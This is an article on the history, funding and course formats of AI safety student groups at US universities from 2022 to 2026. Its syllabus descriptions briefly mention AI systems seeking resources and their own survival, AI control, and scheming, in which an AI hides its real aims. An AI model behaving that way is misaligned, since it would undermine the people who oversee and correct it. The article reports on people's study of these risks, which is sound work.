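# AI safety student groups at US universities beyond Harvard, MIT and Stanford, 2022 to 2025

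## The first groups and the model they shared, 2022

An AI safety group is a student club focused on reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Its members study those risks, take up research and help one another find jobs in the field. Most groups recruit through an introductory fellowship, which is usually an unpaid reading and discussion course lasting about six to eight weeks. Participants meet weekly in small cohorts, each led by a facilitator who is usually another student. The students who run the club are called organizers.

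AI safety student groups began to appear at US universities in 2022. Those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford became the best known, but students at Georgia Tech, the University of Virginia, Northwestern, Columbia and New York University were also setting up AI safety courses that year. Most of the evidence about that first year, including the figures for attendance and career plans, comes from the organizers, who often wrote to find mentors or money, or to encourage others to copy them.

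### Why universities

Mukobi, who drew up the plan for Stanford's group in 2022, set out the case as a list of assumptions. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, had too few people working on it. Universities had many students with suitable abilities, in policy, security and operations as well as computer science, and a good number of them were going into other fields only because they had never come across the subject. Others cared about it but lacked the skills, the confidence or a mentor. A club could help with all of these problems without much work. Mukobi roughly estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour meetings with individual members and run an event.

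Mukobi also addressed the objection that the field might need a few exceptional people and gain little from many merely good ones. Mukobi replied that a field finds exceptional people by recruiting widely, because a larger sample contains more of them, and that work outside pure research had room for good people too. The first argument holds only if some of the exceptional students would not have found AI safety on their own. Mukobi believed this was the case, especially for non-technical roles, but had not measured it.

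### Harvard, MIT and Stanford

The Harvard AI Safety Team began in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper. MIT AI Alignment, or MAIA, began the same year, and Stanford AI Alignment split off that spring from the campus club for effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The three groups followed a similar plan. Organizers put newcomers into small reading groups, took the keenest to retreats with working researchers, and steered them towards research projects and jobs. At Harvard and MIT, organizers pitched alignment to mathematics and computer science students as an absorbing technical problem first and a moral cause second.

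In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups drew over 230 applicants to their joint fellowship, the organizers reported in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). They enrolled about 130 in 13 reading groups that met weekly, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote the update. Two retreats brought together 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, the main early funder of such groups. A separate programme paired 20 students with research mentors. Dropout was noticeably higher at MIT, where the group started later in the term and had no office.

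### AGI Safety Fundamentals

On most campuses the readings came from a single syllabus, AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, where newcomers kept turning up, failing to follow the technical papers and leaving. In January 2021 Richard Ngo, then a PhD student there, drew up an introductory course for them, and Dewi Erwan, a local organizer, ran it. Because of the pandemic, Erwan took applications online for the second round instead of running a larger course in Cambridge, and 230 people from around the world applied. The syllabus was mostly existing papers, blog posts and lectures, put in a sensible order with a guide for facilitators, so a student who knew the readings could run the course locally without designing anything.

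A cohort in 2022 had four to six participants and a facilitator, and met for an hour and a half each week. Organizers told participants to expect about two and a half hours of reading and exercises beforehand. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* put the preparation at about two hours in the version from later that year. Each week had core readings, a choice of exercises and discussion prompts. Participants did not need to know machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and the course did not teach programming.

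The first half dealt with the problem. After an optional week on neural networks and other basics, participants discussed what AGI would be and when it might arrive. The second week covered how a system could end up with goals its makers never intended, either because they rewarded the wrong behaviour or because the system learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. In one prompt, participants considered how far humans are misaligned with evolution, which "rewarded" them for having children. The third week covered how misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe. According to some readings, AI progress would speed up abruptly once AI systems could improve themselves. Others, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, described disasters that did not require such a jump.

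The second half covered remedies. One week was on training AI on human behaviour and judgement. Reward modelling turns people's ratings of a system's behaviour into the signal that trains it, while in inverse reinforcement learning the system infers what people want from how they act. The next week covered scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work too complex for a person to check directly, and the proposal to break such work into pieces a person can check. The remaining weeks covered interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network; agent foundations, which looks for mathematical descriptions of how an AI relates to its surroundings; and AI governance and careers. Participants then had about four weeks for a project of their own.

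The Harvard and MIT organizers found a weakness in this order. Many of their participants liked the interpretability readings best, but those came in weeks seven and eight of the local version, after many others had quit.

### What other campuses copied

The groups elsewhere started too early to be copies of those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Georgia Tech's course began in February 2022, in the same season that students were founding the Harvard and Stanford groups. That spring, nine university groups ran the alignment course, which used Ngo's reading list: Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Oxford, Cambridge and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Columbia's EA club ran a reading group on its own syllabus, which required less time each week. *AI writeup part 1*, written by a Virginia student named Sophia as part of an independent study with Professor Anton Korinek,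 summarizes a semester of readings taken mainly from the 2022 syllabus.

The weekly format was older still. In 2019, Casper described the Arete Fellowship, a nine-week programme run by Harvard's undergraduate EA club, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion over dinner each week. Of 45 students who started in 2018–19, 43 finished. Casper put the materials online for anyone to reuse, and EA clubs at MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston and North Carolina soon adopted them. Ngo later modelled the format of AGI Safety Fundamentals on EA university programmes of this sort. The word "fellowship" also came from these programmes. Elmore, who helped run a career fellowship for Harvard graduate students in 2018, explained that the EA organizers used the term as often as they could because it looked better on a résumé than "club" or "reading group".

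The idea of a club devoted only to AI safety passed among a handful of organizers, in more than one direction. A student at MIT first suggested it to an organizer at Georgia Tech. Mukobi then credited much of the Stanford plan to Michael Chen of Georgia Tech's EA club and Alexander Davies, who founded the Harvard team.

The Harvard and MIT groups had advantages that were hard to reproduce elsewhere, chiefly their people. All but one of their facilitators had done research on the subject they taught, and most were PhD students. More than a dozen organizers gave over ten hours a week each, several of them close to full time. When the organizers published their update, a founder of the new group at the University of Southern California replied with a long list of questions. The California group wanted to start a research programme but had nobody with that kind of experience. One of the Harvard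 and MIT organizers advised teaching machine learning skills instead, because badly mentored projects can put students off the whole field. The Southern California group had already added coding assignments from another course to the common syllabus, and its founder had the impression that members preferred those.

The practice of reading during meetings probably spread from Harvard and MIT to other groups. The Harvard team set aside meeting time for silent reading, and in autumn 2022 the joint fellowship ran two-hour sessions with no homework. Organizers thought this helped participants understand the texts and argue about them. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA clubs, was directing organizers to a version of AGI Safety Fundamentals with all the reading done in a two-hour session. Other groups also wanted the reputation that the Harvard and MIT groups had.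 In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv (2025) named those two as the best at building a brand, while Georgia Tech's own fellowship still followed a condensed form of the course that Ngo had started.

### Georgia Tech and the EA clubs

Students at Georgia Tech started an EA club in August 2021, before there was an AI safety group. From February to April 2022, the club ran AGI Safety Fundamentals for 33 participants. The organizers recruited mostly through university mailing lists, including a newsletter that reached every computing student. Their publicity covered current deep learning research, and they offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 30 of the participants had had no previous contact with the club. By the end of the course, about 15 planned to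 work in AI safety, according to the organizers. That is a high share, but these were only intentions, and some students had known about AI safety before they applied.

That same year, Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative, which has carried on this work at the university since, according to a 2026 article from Georgia Tech. The article does not mention the EA club. The evidence for a connection between the club and the initiative is the order of events and the club organizers' recommendations in 2022. The organizers had noticed that the term "effective altruism" meant nothing to the average computer science student, and they thought AI safety activities would be easier to market under an AI safety name.

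Experience elsewhere supported them, at least on recruitment. Jeyapragasan, in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" stands for "community building"), reported that MIT students submitted about five times as many applications for AI safety programmes as for EA ones after similar publicity, and that Harvard and Stanford had seen a similar pattern. An organizer at Carnegie Mellon added that AI safety events there were also popular, and that few attendees also went to EA events. Stanford's EA club had another reason to separate the two, as some of its members had complained that it seemed to be only about AI.

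Not everyone in the EA movement thought the new clubs were the better investment. In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* (2023), McCurdy pointed out that the success stories were only about a year old and came from top universities with unusually able organizers and ample funding. The clubs might not last, or might not work elsewhere. McCurdy also argued that if the field lacked senior researchers and theorists, recruiting from PhD programmes looked like a more direct remedy than a social club for undergraduates. Georgia Tech's 33 participants are some evidence that the clubs could work elsewhere, since the EA club there was six months old when the course began. In 2023 it was too early for evidence on whether the groups would last.

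### Early counts and early worries

Around the middle of 2022 an organizer counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA university groups. The same organizer put the number at about 30 by November. Both figures are worldwide and include EA clubs that ran an AI safety course on the side. The list behind the first figure actually has 17 groups. Six were in Britain or Canada, and three were at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The other eight, all listed as EA clubs, were at Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Columbia, New York University, Georgetown, Berkeley and UCLA. So the rise from 16 to about 30 shows that AI safety teaching spread quickly, but not how many new AI safety clubs formed in the United States.

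The people urging students to start groups also warned that a group could do harm in two ways. It could make a bad impression, because AI safety is easy to describe in a way that sounds absurd, and a clumsy mass email might put off a whole department. They advised new organizers to start small and show drafts to someone else before writing to every student, and suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity. Talk of how powerful AI could become could also make some students want to build it, particularly if they heard about the economic promise and missed the argument about safety.

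These two pieces of caution conflict. A flyer about exciting deep learning research, with the word "risk" removed, will attract students who like deep learning. At Southern California, a good share of the members were still unconvinced after a semester that AGI threatened human survival, and the founder planned to add more readings on the point. Mukobi planned to manage the problem at Stanford by selecting students who were reasonably altruistic and concerned about safety.

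Jeyapragasan thought that past alignment writing and recruiting had significantly sped up AI development, perhaps by more than they had helped to make it safe, but that by 2023 there was so much excitement about AI that student clubs could add little to it. Some readers who replied were less sure. Two knew of people who had come through AI safety programmes or wanted to work in the field, but were applying for, or had already taken, jobs building more capable AI because they could not find safety jobs.

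## New groups and the money behind them, 2023 to 2025

The number of AI safety groups kept rising after the first year. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) reported "dozens" of active groups by December 2023. In 2024 organizers from 13 groups put the worldwide total at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Both are estimates by people inside the field, and neither separates American groups from the rest. The figure of 70 covers only AI safety groups, many of which had split off from EA clubs, so it is not directly comparable with the broader count of about 30 from November 2022.

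### When each group began

Student clubs rarely have a clear founding date. Some started as a reading group inside an EA club and took their own name later, and many have websites that describe their current activities but not their history. The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, however, says it was founded in spring 2023. The Yale Daily News article *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* dates Yale's AI policy group to 2023 and its alignment group to 2024.

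The evidence for when other groups began is less direct. The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) posted on its website about its "first admin meeting of 2025", held that February, so the club had probably existed in 2024. UC San Diego (2025) lists 10 September 2025 as the date it created its alignment club's entry in the register of student organizations, but the club may only have been renewing its registration for the new academic year. Berkeley's group was running before Open Philanthropy changed its name in late 2025, because by then it had received a grant from Good Ventures, a foundation that gives money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

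For several large universities, the earliest evidence of an AI safety group is a list, last updated in April 2024, of places where Open Philanthropy had paid people to run student groups. This evidence is weak because the same programme also paid for EA clubs. George Washington University is on the list, for example, although no student group there specialized in AI until after the summer of 2025.

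Other clubs have only undated pages. The Michigan AI Safety Initiative, the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative and Princeton AI Alignment have entries on the EA Forum, the EA movement's main discussion site. AI Alignment @ Illinois and the Cornell AI Alignment Club have their own websites, and the University of Washington's *Student organizations* lists a registered alignment club. In the table, "active by 2026" means only that a club had an undated page online by that year.

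| University | Group | First documented activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative | Began in spring 2023 | Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative |
| Yale | YAIPI (AI policy) | Began in 2023 | Yale Daily News |
| Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie AI Safety Initiative | AI safety events on campus by 2023 | An organizer's reply to Jeyapragasan |
| Yale | Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment | Began in 2024 | Yale Daily News |
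| Michigan | Michigan AI Safety Initiative | Paid organizer by April 2024, perhaps for an EA club | Open Philanthropy |
| Cornell | Cornell AI Alignment Club | Paid organizer by April 2024, perhaps for an EA club | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton | Princeton AI Alignment | Paid organizer by April 2024, perhaps for an EA club | Open Philanthropy |
| Pennsylvania | Name not stated | Paid organizer by April 2024, perhaps for an EA club | Open Philanthropy |
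| UT Austin | Name not stated | Paid organizer by April 2024, perhaps for an EA club | Open Philanthropy |
| Columbia | Columbia AI Alignment Club | Active by February 2025 | CAIAC |
| UC San Diego | AI Alignment at UC San Diego | Active by September 2025 | UC San Diego |
| Berkeley | Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students | Active by 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Illinois | AI Alignment @ Illinois | Active by 2026 | AI Alignment @ Illinois |
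| Washington | AI Alignment at the University of Washington | Active by 2026 | University of Washington |

Some campuses had AI safety activity before these dates. EA clubs at Berkeley, Columbia and Northwestern had taken up the subject by 2022. Northwestern now has a dedicated group too, with separate fellowships in technical safety and AI governance.

### Wisconsin

The university and a local business magazine have both written about the Wisconsin group, so its growth is easier to follow than that of most groups. Students at Madison started it as an "incubator for high-impact careers" in AI safety. They planned to teach members about the risks of advanced AI and then help them gain technical skills and find work. By April 2024, about a year after the group started, Open Philanthropy had paid at least one person to organize students at the university, though possibly for the EA club instead.

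The group also joined a network run by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organization that promoted legislation against catastrophic AI risks. According to the Center's *Policy Advocacy Network*, the network included 25 student groups, with over 150 members taking part. Members built interactive demonstrations of AI systems' capabilities and vulnerabilities and showed them to policymakers. Wisconsin students presented on the dangers of AI at the Rayburn House Office Building, according to Robey's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI*. This was probably the event on 24 February 2025 that the Center described in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025).

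The group's director in 2025 was William Anderson, an undergraduate studying computer science, data science and mathematics. Anderson spent that summer as a research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and was also on the programme of Wisconsin's IT conference, according to a speaker's profile, UW–Madison's *Anderson, William*. In October Anderson joined a state legislator and a company founder on a panel for local businesses, which IB Madison covered in *Keeping a close eye on AI*. Anderson compared AI safety to the seatbelts and brakes that make people willing to use cars, and advised companies to treat AI agents as untrusted insiders. This was largely a case for reliable products, which suited the audience, but Anderson also said that researchers do not fundamentally understand what goals AI systems have, the concern that led students to found these groups.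 Anderson named Boston, Berkeley, Washington and London as the field's four hubs and hoped Madison would become the fifth within five years.

On Saturday 21 February 2026 the group held its first AI Meets Society symposium with the university's School of Computer, Data and Information Sciences. Robey reported that over 150 students, researchers and policymakers attended. Speakers included people from the state legislature, MIT and Brown University. UW–Madison's *AI Meets Society (AIMS) Symposium* advertised one session on the current state of AI and another on its future, each with four short talks, a panel and workshops, and assumed no prior expertise.

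The attendance figure comes from the university, which co-hosted the event, and is not a count of members. Many attendees may have had no interest in catastrophic risk, since the programme also covered AI's current uses and its effects on the economy and the law. The symposium is better evidence of the group's standing than of its size, because a school of the university co-hosted a full-day conference with a student club within three years of the club's founding.

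The group also survived changes of leadership, which organizers elsewhere had described in 2024 as a significant challenge. By the time of the symposium, its co-presidents included Anaya Mandal, a computer science student. Another former director, Jeremy Kintana, had joined Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds many of these groups, by the time Chin and Rodskog published *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026).

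### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's main programme for student organizers was the University Organizer Fellowship, which made grants to people who ran or supported student groups concerned with the long-term future. These groups could focus on AI safety, EA, rationality or another cause. Open Philanthropy put the total for 2022 to 2024 at about $5.87 million.

AI safety groups in the United States received only part of that sum. The list of recipients covers more than 100 locations, from Manila to Cape Town, and some entries are city EA groups with no university in their name. An even split would give each location roughly $50,000 over the three years, although the actual grants probably varied a great deal. The list includes Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, Pennsylvania, UT Austin, Georgia Tech and Wisconsin, but not Illinois, the University of Washington, Northwestern, Purdue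 or UC San Diego. Open Philanthropy presented the list as examples, so students at those last five universities may also have received money.

A few groups got much larger grants of their own. Good Ventures recorded $227,000 for Berkeley's student group, paid to the university. Harvard's and MIT's groups together received $1.17 million towards operating costs in October 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The money went through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a separate organization that had already received support in December 2023. If the two groups shared the 2024 grant equally, each got about two and a half times as much as Berkeley's, though the grants may have covered different lengths of time.

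Most clubs had far less money. Open Philanthropy told applicants that groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year for food, supplies, publicity and rooms. Berkeley's grant would have covered more than 20 years of expenses at $10,000 a year. The Harvard and MIT groups already had unusually experienced organizers, so some of the money went to the clubs with the greatest advantages. It may have been well spent, but results from Harvard and MIT are therefore a poor guide to what a club with a few thousand dollars can do.

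Good Ventures recorded a gift of $885,000 over two years to UT Austin for AI safety research and for bringing people into the field. The gift was for work led by academics, with Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox in charge, though it could easily be mistaken for student group funding. The only sign of Open Philanthropy's money reaching student organizers at UT Austin is the university's place on the fellowship list.

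### The end of undergraduate stipends

Before 2025, Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship could pay students for their time as well as their clubs' expenses. On 1 January 2025, Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organizers, though graduate students could still apply and clubs could still claim expenses. On the same date, it stopped taking applications from EA groups and referred them to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

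The stipends for two or three organizers could cost more than everything else a club did. Open Philanthropy usually calculated them at $25 to $32 an hour in the United States and paid them as a lump sum. At those rates, a graduate student who organized for ten hours a week over two 15-week terms would receive between $7,500 and $9,600, about as much as a fairly large group's yearly expenses.

After the change, undergraduates who spent the same ten hours a week on a club were not paid, which matters most to students who need a paid job during term. The change also gave clubs a reason to recruit graduate students as leaders, but organizers said in 2024 that graduate students were hard to attract, especially for groups that did not already have any.

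### Kairos and Pathfinder

Before 2025, organizers usually got money from one organization and advice from another. Kairos took over both jobs. It grew out of a project at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which for two semesters had been matching AI safety organizers with experienced mentors. In the plan for that project, Covarrubias argued that AI safety groups needed specialized help because they had to teach technical skills and explain themselves differently from EA groups. The existing mentoring program was also closely associated with EA in public, which was a drawback for clubs trying to reach students outside the movement. Covarrubias proposed a library of guides for organizers, a new mentoring scheme called the Fieldbuilder Support Program, and a separate organization to run them within about six months, but the project was not meant to hand out money.

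In October 2024 Open Philanthropy granted Kairos $886,285 to provide AI safety groups with advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring, according to *Kairos Project*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record. That was less than the Harvard and MIT groups received in the same month for their operating costs.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it generally wanted to move its small grant programmes to other organizations when it could, and had previously lacked a clear candidate to fund AI safety groups. It also thought that organizers had done better with more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed and called their work "extremely impactful".

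Kairos combined funding and mentoring in a semester-long programme, which Covarrubias and Topaz announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025). Kairos pairs each student it accepts with a mentor, an experienced organizer, for regular calls, and gives the student's group an initial $500. The student and mentor then draft a budget, which Kairos uses to set the group's longer-term funding. Some graduate organizers can also receive a stipend. Established organizers who do not need a mentor can apply for funding alone at any time of year, including for a single event such as a hackathon. Kairos said its funding levels and selectivity would be about the same as Open Philanthropy's had been.

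The method of payment changed more. Under the old programme, money for a club's expenses went into an organizer's own bank account, which could complicate that student's taxes. Most student clubs are not legal entities, and Kairos told applicants that university recognition does not count as legal status. For these clubs, Kairos provides the money, and a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), acts as legal sponsor and gives the organizer a payment card with a spending limit. Groups that have their own legal entity get an ordinary grant. The card lets the sponsor see more of what a club buys than Open Philanthropy could after paying a lump sum.

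In a call for a later round, Topaz invited applications from anyone who helped lead a university AI safety group or planned to found one, provided they could explain the main risks to a beginner. Groups could focus on technical research, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems, and could spend the money on expenses ranging from computing power to pizza. Mentors normally needed at least a year's experience of running a group.

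Kairos reported 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries for autumn 2025. It also reported that it had supported over 120 organizers and "incubated" more than 40 groups, without defining the term. Some of those groups might have formed anyway, so the figure measures Kairos's reach better than its effect. The programme has continued since, and Kairos was recruiting mentors for autumn 2026 in *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!*

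Having one place to go for money and advice is simpler for organizers, but it also leaves them more dependent on a single small nonprofit, Kairos. A group that Kairos turns down can no longer apply to Open Philanthropy's university programme, which had been the obvious alternative.

### Universities still without a group

Most leading American universities still had no AI safety group in July 2026. Chin and Rodskog, who had each founded a group, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100. They were announcing a Kairos-funded project to start more groups, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also listed the 36 universities and colleges where they most wanted to find founders, including Pennsylvania, Duke, New York University and the University of Southern California.

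Some of those 36 places had received money or had student groups before. Nine are also on Open Philanthropy's April 2024 list, and five (Duke, New York University, Notre Dame, Ohio State and Brigham Young) had a group in the Center for AI Policy's network. Some of these clubs may have closed, and others may have been EA or general AI clubs that Chin and Rodskog would not have counted. Either way, a grant to a student organizer did not reliably result in a lasting AI safety group.

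Chin and Rodskog thought the main obstacle was finding founders. A student at a university without a group had to learn about AI safety elsewhere, find out about programmes like Pathfinder, and be willing to start a club. The founder of George Washington's AI policy group took a similar path. That student arrived in 2023 to study political science, became convinced of AGI's importance through reading and an online governance course in 2024, and worked for an AI safety nonprofit in summer 2025 before starting the group.

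Few students do all of this unprompted. Those who might are often busy with other ambitious plans, and Chin and Rodskog added that becoming "the AI safety person" on a campus can be frightening. They planned to search for likely founders online and through personal contacts, then help them find co-organizers, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. For the most promising groups, they considered doing some of the organizing themselves or sending volunteers from other universities.

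## How the courses changed, 2024 to 2026

In 2022 the standard introductory fellowship required two hours or more of reading and exercises before each meeting. By 2025 several American groups had dropped the homework, and participants did the reading together in a two-hour meeting, usually with a free meal. Many of the readings still came from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and organizers added newer research. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, had taken over the course and renamed it AI Safety Fundamentals.

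### From application to last meeting

Applicants to Georgia Tech's course filled in a fairly demanding form, the *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, probably in early 2025. They attached a résumé, listed their technical experience, and wrote short answers about their career plans and the AI risks they thought most important. They also said how much they would hypothetically bet that they could attend four of the six weeks, presumably so that organizers could spot likely dropouts.

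Carnegie Mellon's course that spring was planned as eight weekly two-hour meetings with no preparation, according to the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025). Lawrence Feng led it, with PhD students as guest facilitators.

The first meeting was on 7 February. Feng's agenda, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, set aside the first 20 minutes for introductions, the course plan, participants' expectations and a short survey. Laptops stayed closed except for notes and quick searches. The group then discussed what AI could do, why people were building it, and what would count as AGI. The longest item, at 30 minutes, was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.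 A short video on faulty AI systems followed.

These items add up to 85 minutes. The readings on catastrophic risk and a discussion in pairs of how soon advanced AI might arrive came after them, under the heading "If time permits". Together the readings and discussion needed about 50 minutes, but only 35 were left.

Feng planned to spend the second week on alignment and the third on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The fourth week would cover scalable oversight. The fifth would cover robustness, which means making models hard to trick or break, and unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from them. The last three weeks would cover mechanistic interpretability; technical governance, which develops technical tools for overseeing AI; and AI control, which seeks to prevent a model from doing harm even if its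 goals are bad. Unlearning and control were new since 2022, and agent foundations was no longer covered.

The course departed slightly from its plan. Feng posted agendas for only five meetings, with a gap of four weeks between the second and third. One meeting covered both alignment and RLHF, and another covered robustness, unlearning and control. The last agenda, for 28 March, is on mechanistic interpretability. There is no agenda for technical governance, so the group either skipped the topic or met without posting one.

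Students who finished a course could go on to other programmes. The Carnegie Mellon AI Safety Initiative's homepage lists an advanced reading group, a research fellowship for people with their own ideas, and a more structured programme in which PhD students supervise set projects.

### Shorter courses and open meetings

Columbia's course in spring 2025 was much like Carnegie Mellon's. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* (2025) advertised eight weekly two-hour meetings, a meal and no outside work, but applicants had to know the basics of machine learning. According to a participant's weekly notes (pranmod01, 2025), the topics by that autumn included forecasts of AI progress, tests for dangerous capabilities, and scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims.

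At UC Irvine, AI Safety UCI (2026) also provided dinner and set no homework for its eight-week course. Each meeting combined reading and discussion and lasted an hour and a half to two hours. Participants who missed meetings could still be considered for membership if they read about half the material on their own or completed BlueDot's course. Much of the syllabus's introduction matches the Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) word for word, so groups were evidently still borrowing one another's materials.

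This format probably spread from the Harvard and MIT organizers, who wrote in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* that they had tested it only in person and did not know whether it would work online. They also thought good facilitators, printed readings and a high bar for admission had contributed to its success at Harvard.

Northwestern still assigned homework, but less of it. Its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) lasted six weeks, with about an hour of reading at home and an hour of discussion. It was open to people with no background in computing or mathematics. Organizers said they couldn't accept more people because they had too few experienced facilitators.

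At Michigan, students could take part without committing to a course. According to MAISI's *Get Involved* (2025), the group planned to hold a one-hour meeting every other Tuesday in autumn 2025, where anyone could watch a video or read an article and discuss it. Students who wanted more could apply for a weekly reading group or join a project applying interpretability to healthcare data.

There was some pressure to shorten the courses. *Intro Seminars*, a ready-made web page for new groups, at first described eight-week courses in alignment and governance, with the alignment reading done in meetings and the governance reading done at home. What appears to be a later version described four meetings for each course, with all the reading done in the meetings.

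Governance courses also became more common. Northwestern's *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* (2026) covered AI in warfare, AI-assisted coups and copyright law. By autumn 2026, the Virginia AI Security Initiative was taking applications for separate fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

### What organizers thought worked

Around the summer of 2024, organizers from 13 groups pooled their experience in a guide, *AI Safety University Organizing*. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online to start work on it. They decided that each group should first write its own account, rather than all writing the guide together, so that they would not simply adopt one another's opinions. Groups at seven of the 11 universities they approached sent one. In August, about 15 organizers met at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, where they voted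 on 21 claims drawn mainly from those accounts and discussed eight of them.

The table gives the votes on the claims that matter most for the courses. The half votes are presumably from people who were undecided.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the readings in session | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
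| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being somewhat "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content, such as writing code | 2.5 | 7 |
| Research projects are generally a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
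| Engineering bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |
| It is fine to share socials or coworking sessions with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

Reading in session was so uncontroversial that nobody asked to discuss it. Organizers had found that many participants did not read carefully at home, and thought people remembered a text better just after reading it. Still, a large share of groups, perhaps most, set the reading as homework. An organizer from a new group in Buenos Aires replied to the guide that most participants there did read beforehand, though almost nobody did the exercises.

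The vote on advertising went against some of the advice from 2022, when people urging students to start groups suggested leaving "existential risk" out of the publicity. The new frankness had limits, as the next vote shows. But the claim put to that vote was badly worded, because anyone who disliked a gloomy tone also had to vote against being as truthful as possible.

The guide's recommendations differ from the votes on several points. It describes hands-on content in introductory courses as beneficial, a view most voters seem to have rejected. The wording explains part of this difference, since the guide refers especially to technical courses and the vote was about introductory fellowships in general. The difference is harder to explain on admissions, where the guide recommends selecting primarily for talent, although three-quarters of the voters had said the opposite. The guide labels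 both recommendations "uncertain" and mentions that organizers disagreed, but someone who skimmed the headings would misjudge what most organizers thought.

All of this is opinion, and only about a dozen people voted on most questions. The voters were committed enough to attend a workshop on running student groups. Nobody had run the same course in two ways and compared the results.

### How close to stay to the EA clubs

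Even after splitting off, AI safety groups often shared organizers and members with EA clubs. Those who wanted more distance argued that some students interested in AI safety stayed away because of EA, and that EA's reputation could affect how people saw the new groups. AI safety might also put off some EA members. Organizers who favored closer ties thought that contact with EA helped motivate people, and that two clubs run by the same students could save effort by working together.

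The vote was 9 to 3.5 against shared socials, but the question was narrow, and the guide expressed uncertainty about whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA. Some organizers suggested holding occasional joint events and otherwise letting the two communities develop separately. Organizers were much warmer towards AI ethics clubs, voting 8 to 0.5 in favour of trying to collaborate, although some worried that a joint introductory course would blur the group's focus.

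### Georgia Tech's admissions and attendance

Georgia Tech's organizers reported receiving over 160 applications in the 2024–25 academic year and running 16 cohorts of six to eight students (Yixiong and Parv). That makes roughly 96 to 128 places, so the course probably accepted well over half of its applicants. Cohorts met for 90 minutes a week for six weeks. Fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, but over 90% of the engaged members and organizers had taken the course. The organizers therefore saw it as a way to reach nearly everyone they wanted, along with many people who would not stay involved.

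The following year they added figures for a policy course. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported how many people applied and how many were accepted, and the acceptance rates in the last column are calculated from those numbers.

| Term and track | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Autumn 2025, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
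| Spring 2026, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring 2026, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Over the year the group accepted about 47% of applicants, close to the rate of around half that Harvard's group reports in *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The rate rose sharply from autumn to spring because applications fell by more than half while the number of places hardly changed, from about 80 to 89. The autumn course was therefore selective mainly because it was full. The organizers regretted this and said they had missed several excellent applicants. Because selection is unreliable, they advised other groups to run more fellowships if there were enough promising people to fill them.

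When places were short, graduate students were more likely than undergraduates to be accepted. In autumn, the technical course accepted 18 of 67 undergraduates (27%), 18 of 34 master's students (53%) and 9 of 20 PhD students (45%). This fits the plan Yixiong and Parv had set out in 2025. They expected advanced AI soon, and thought a first-year student would need at least two years to become useful to industry, whereas many graduate students only had to redirect their research.

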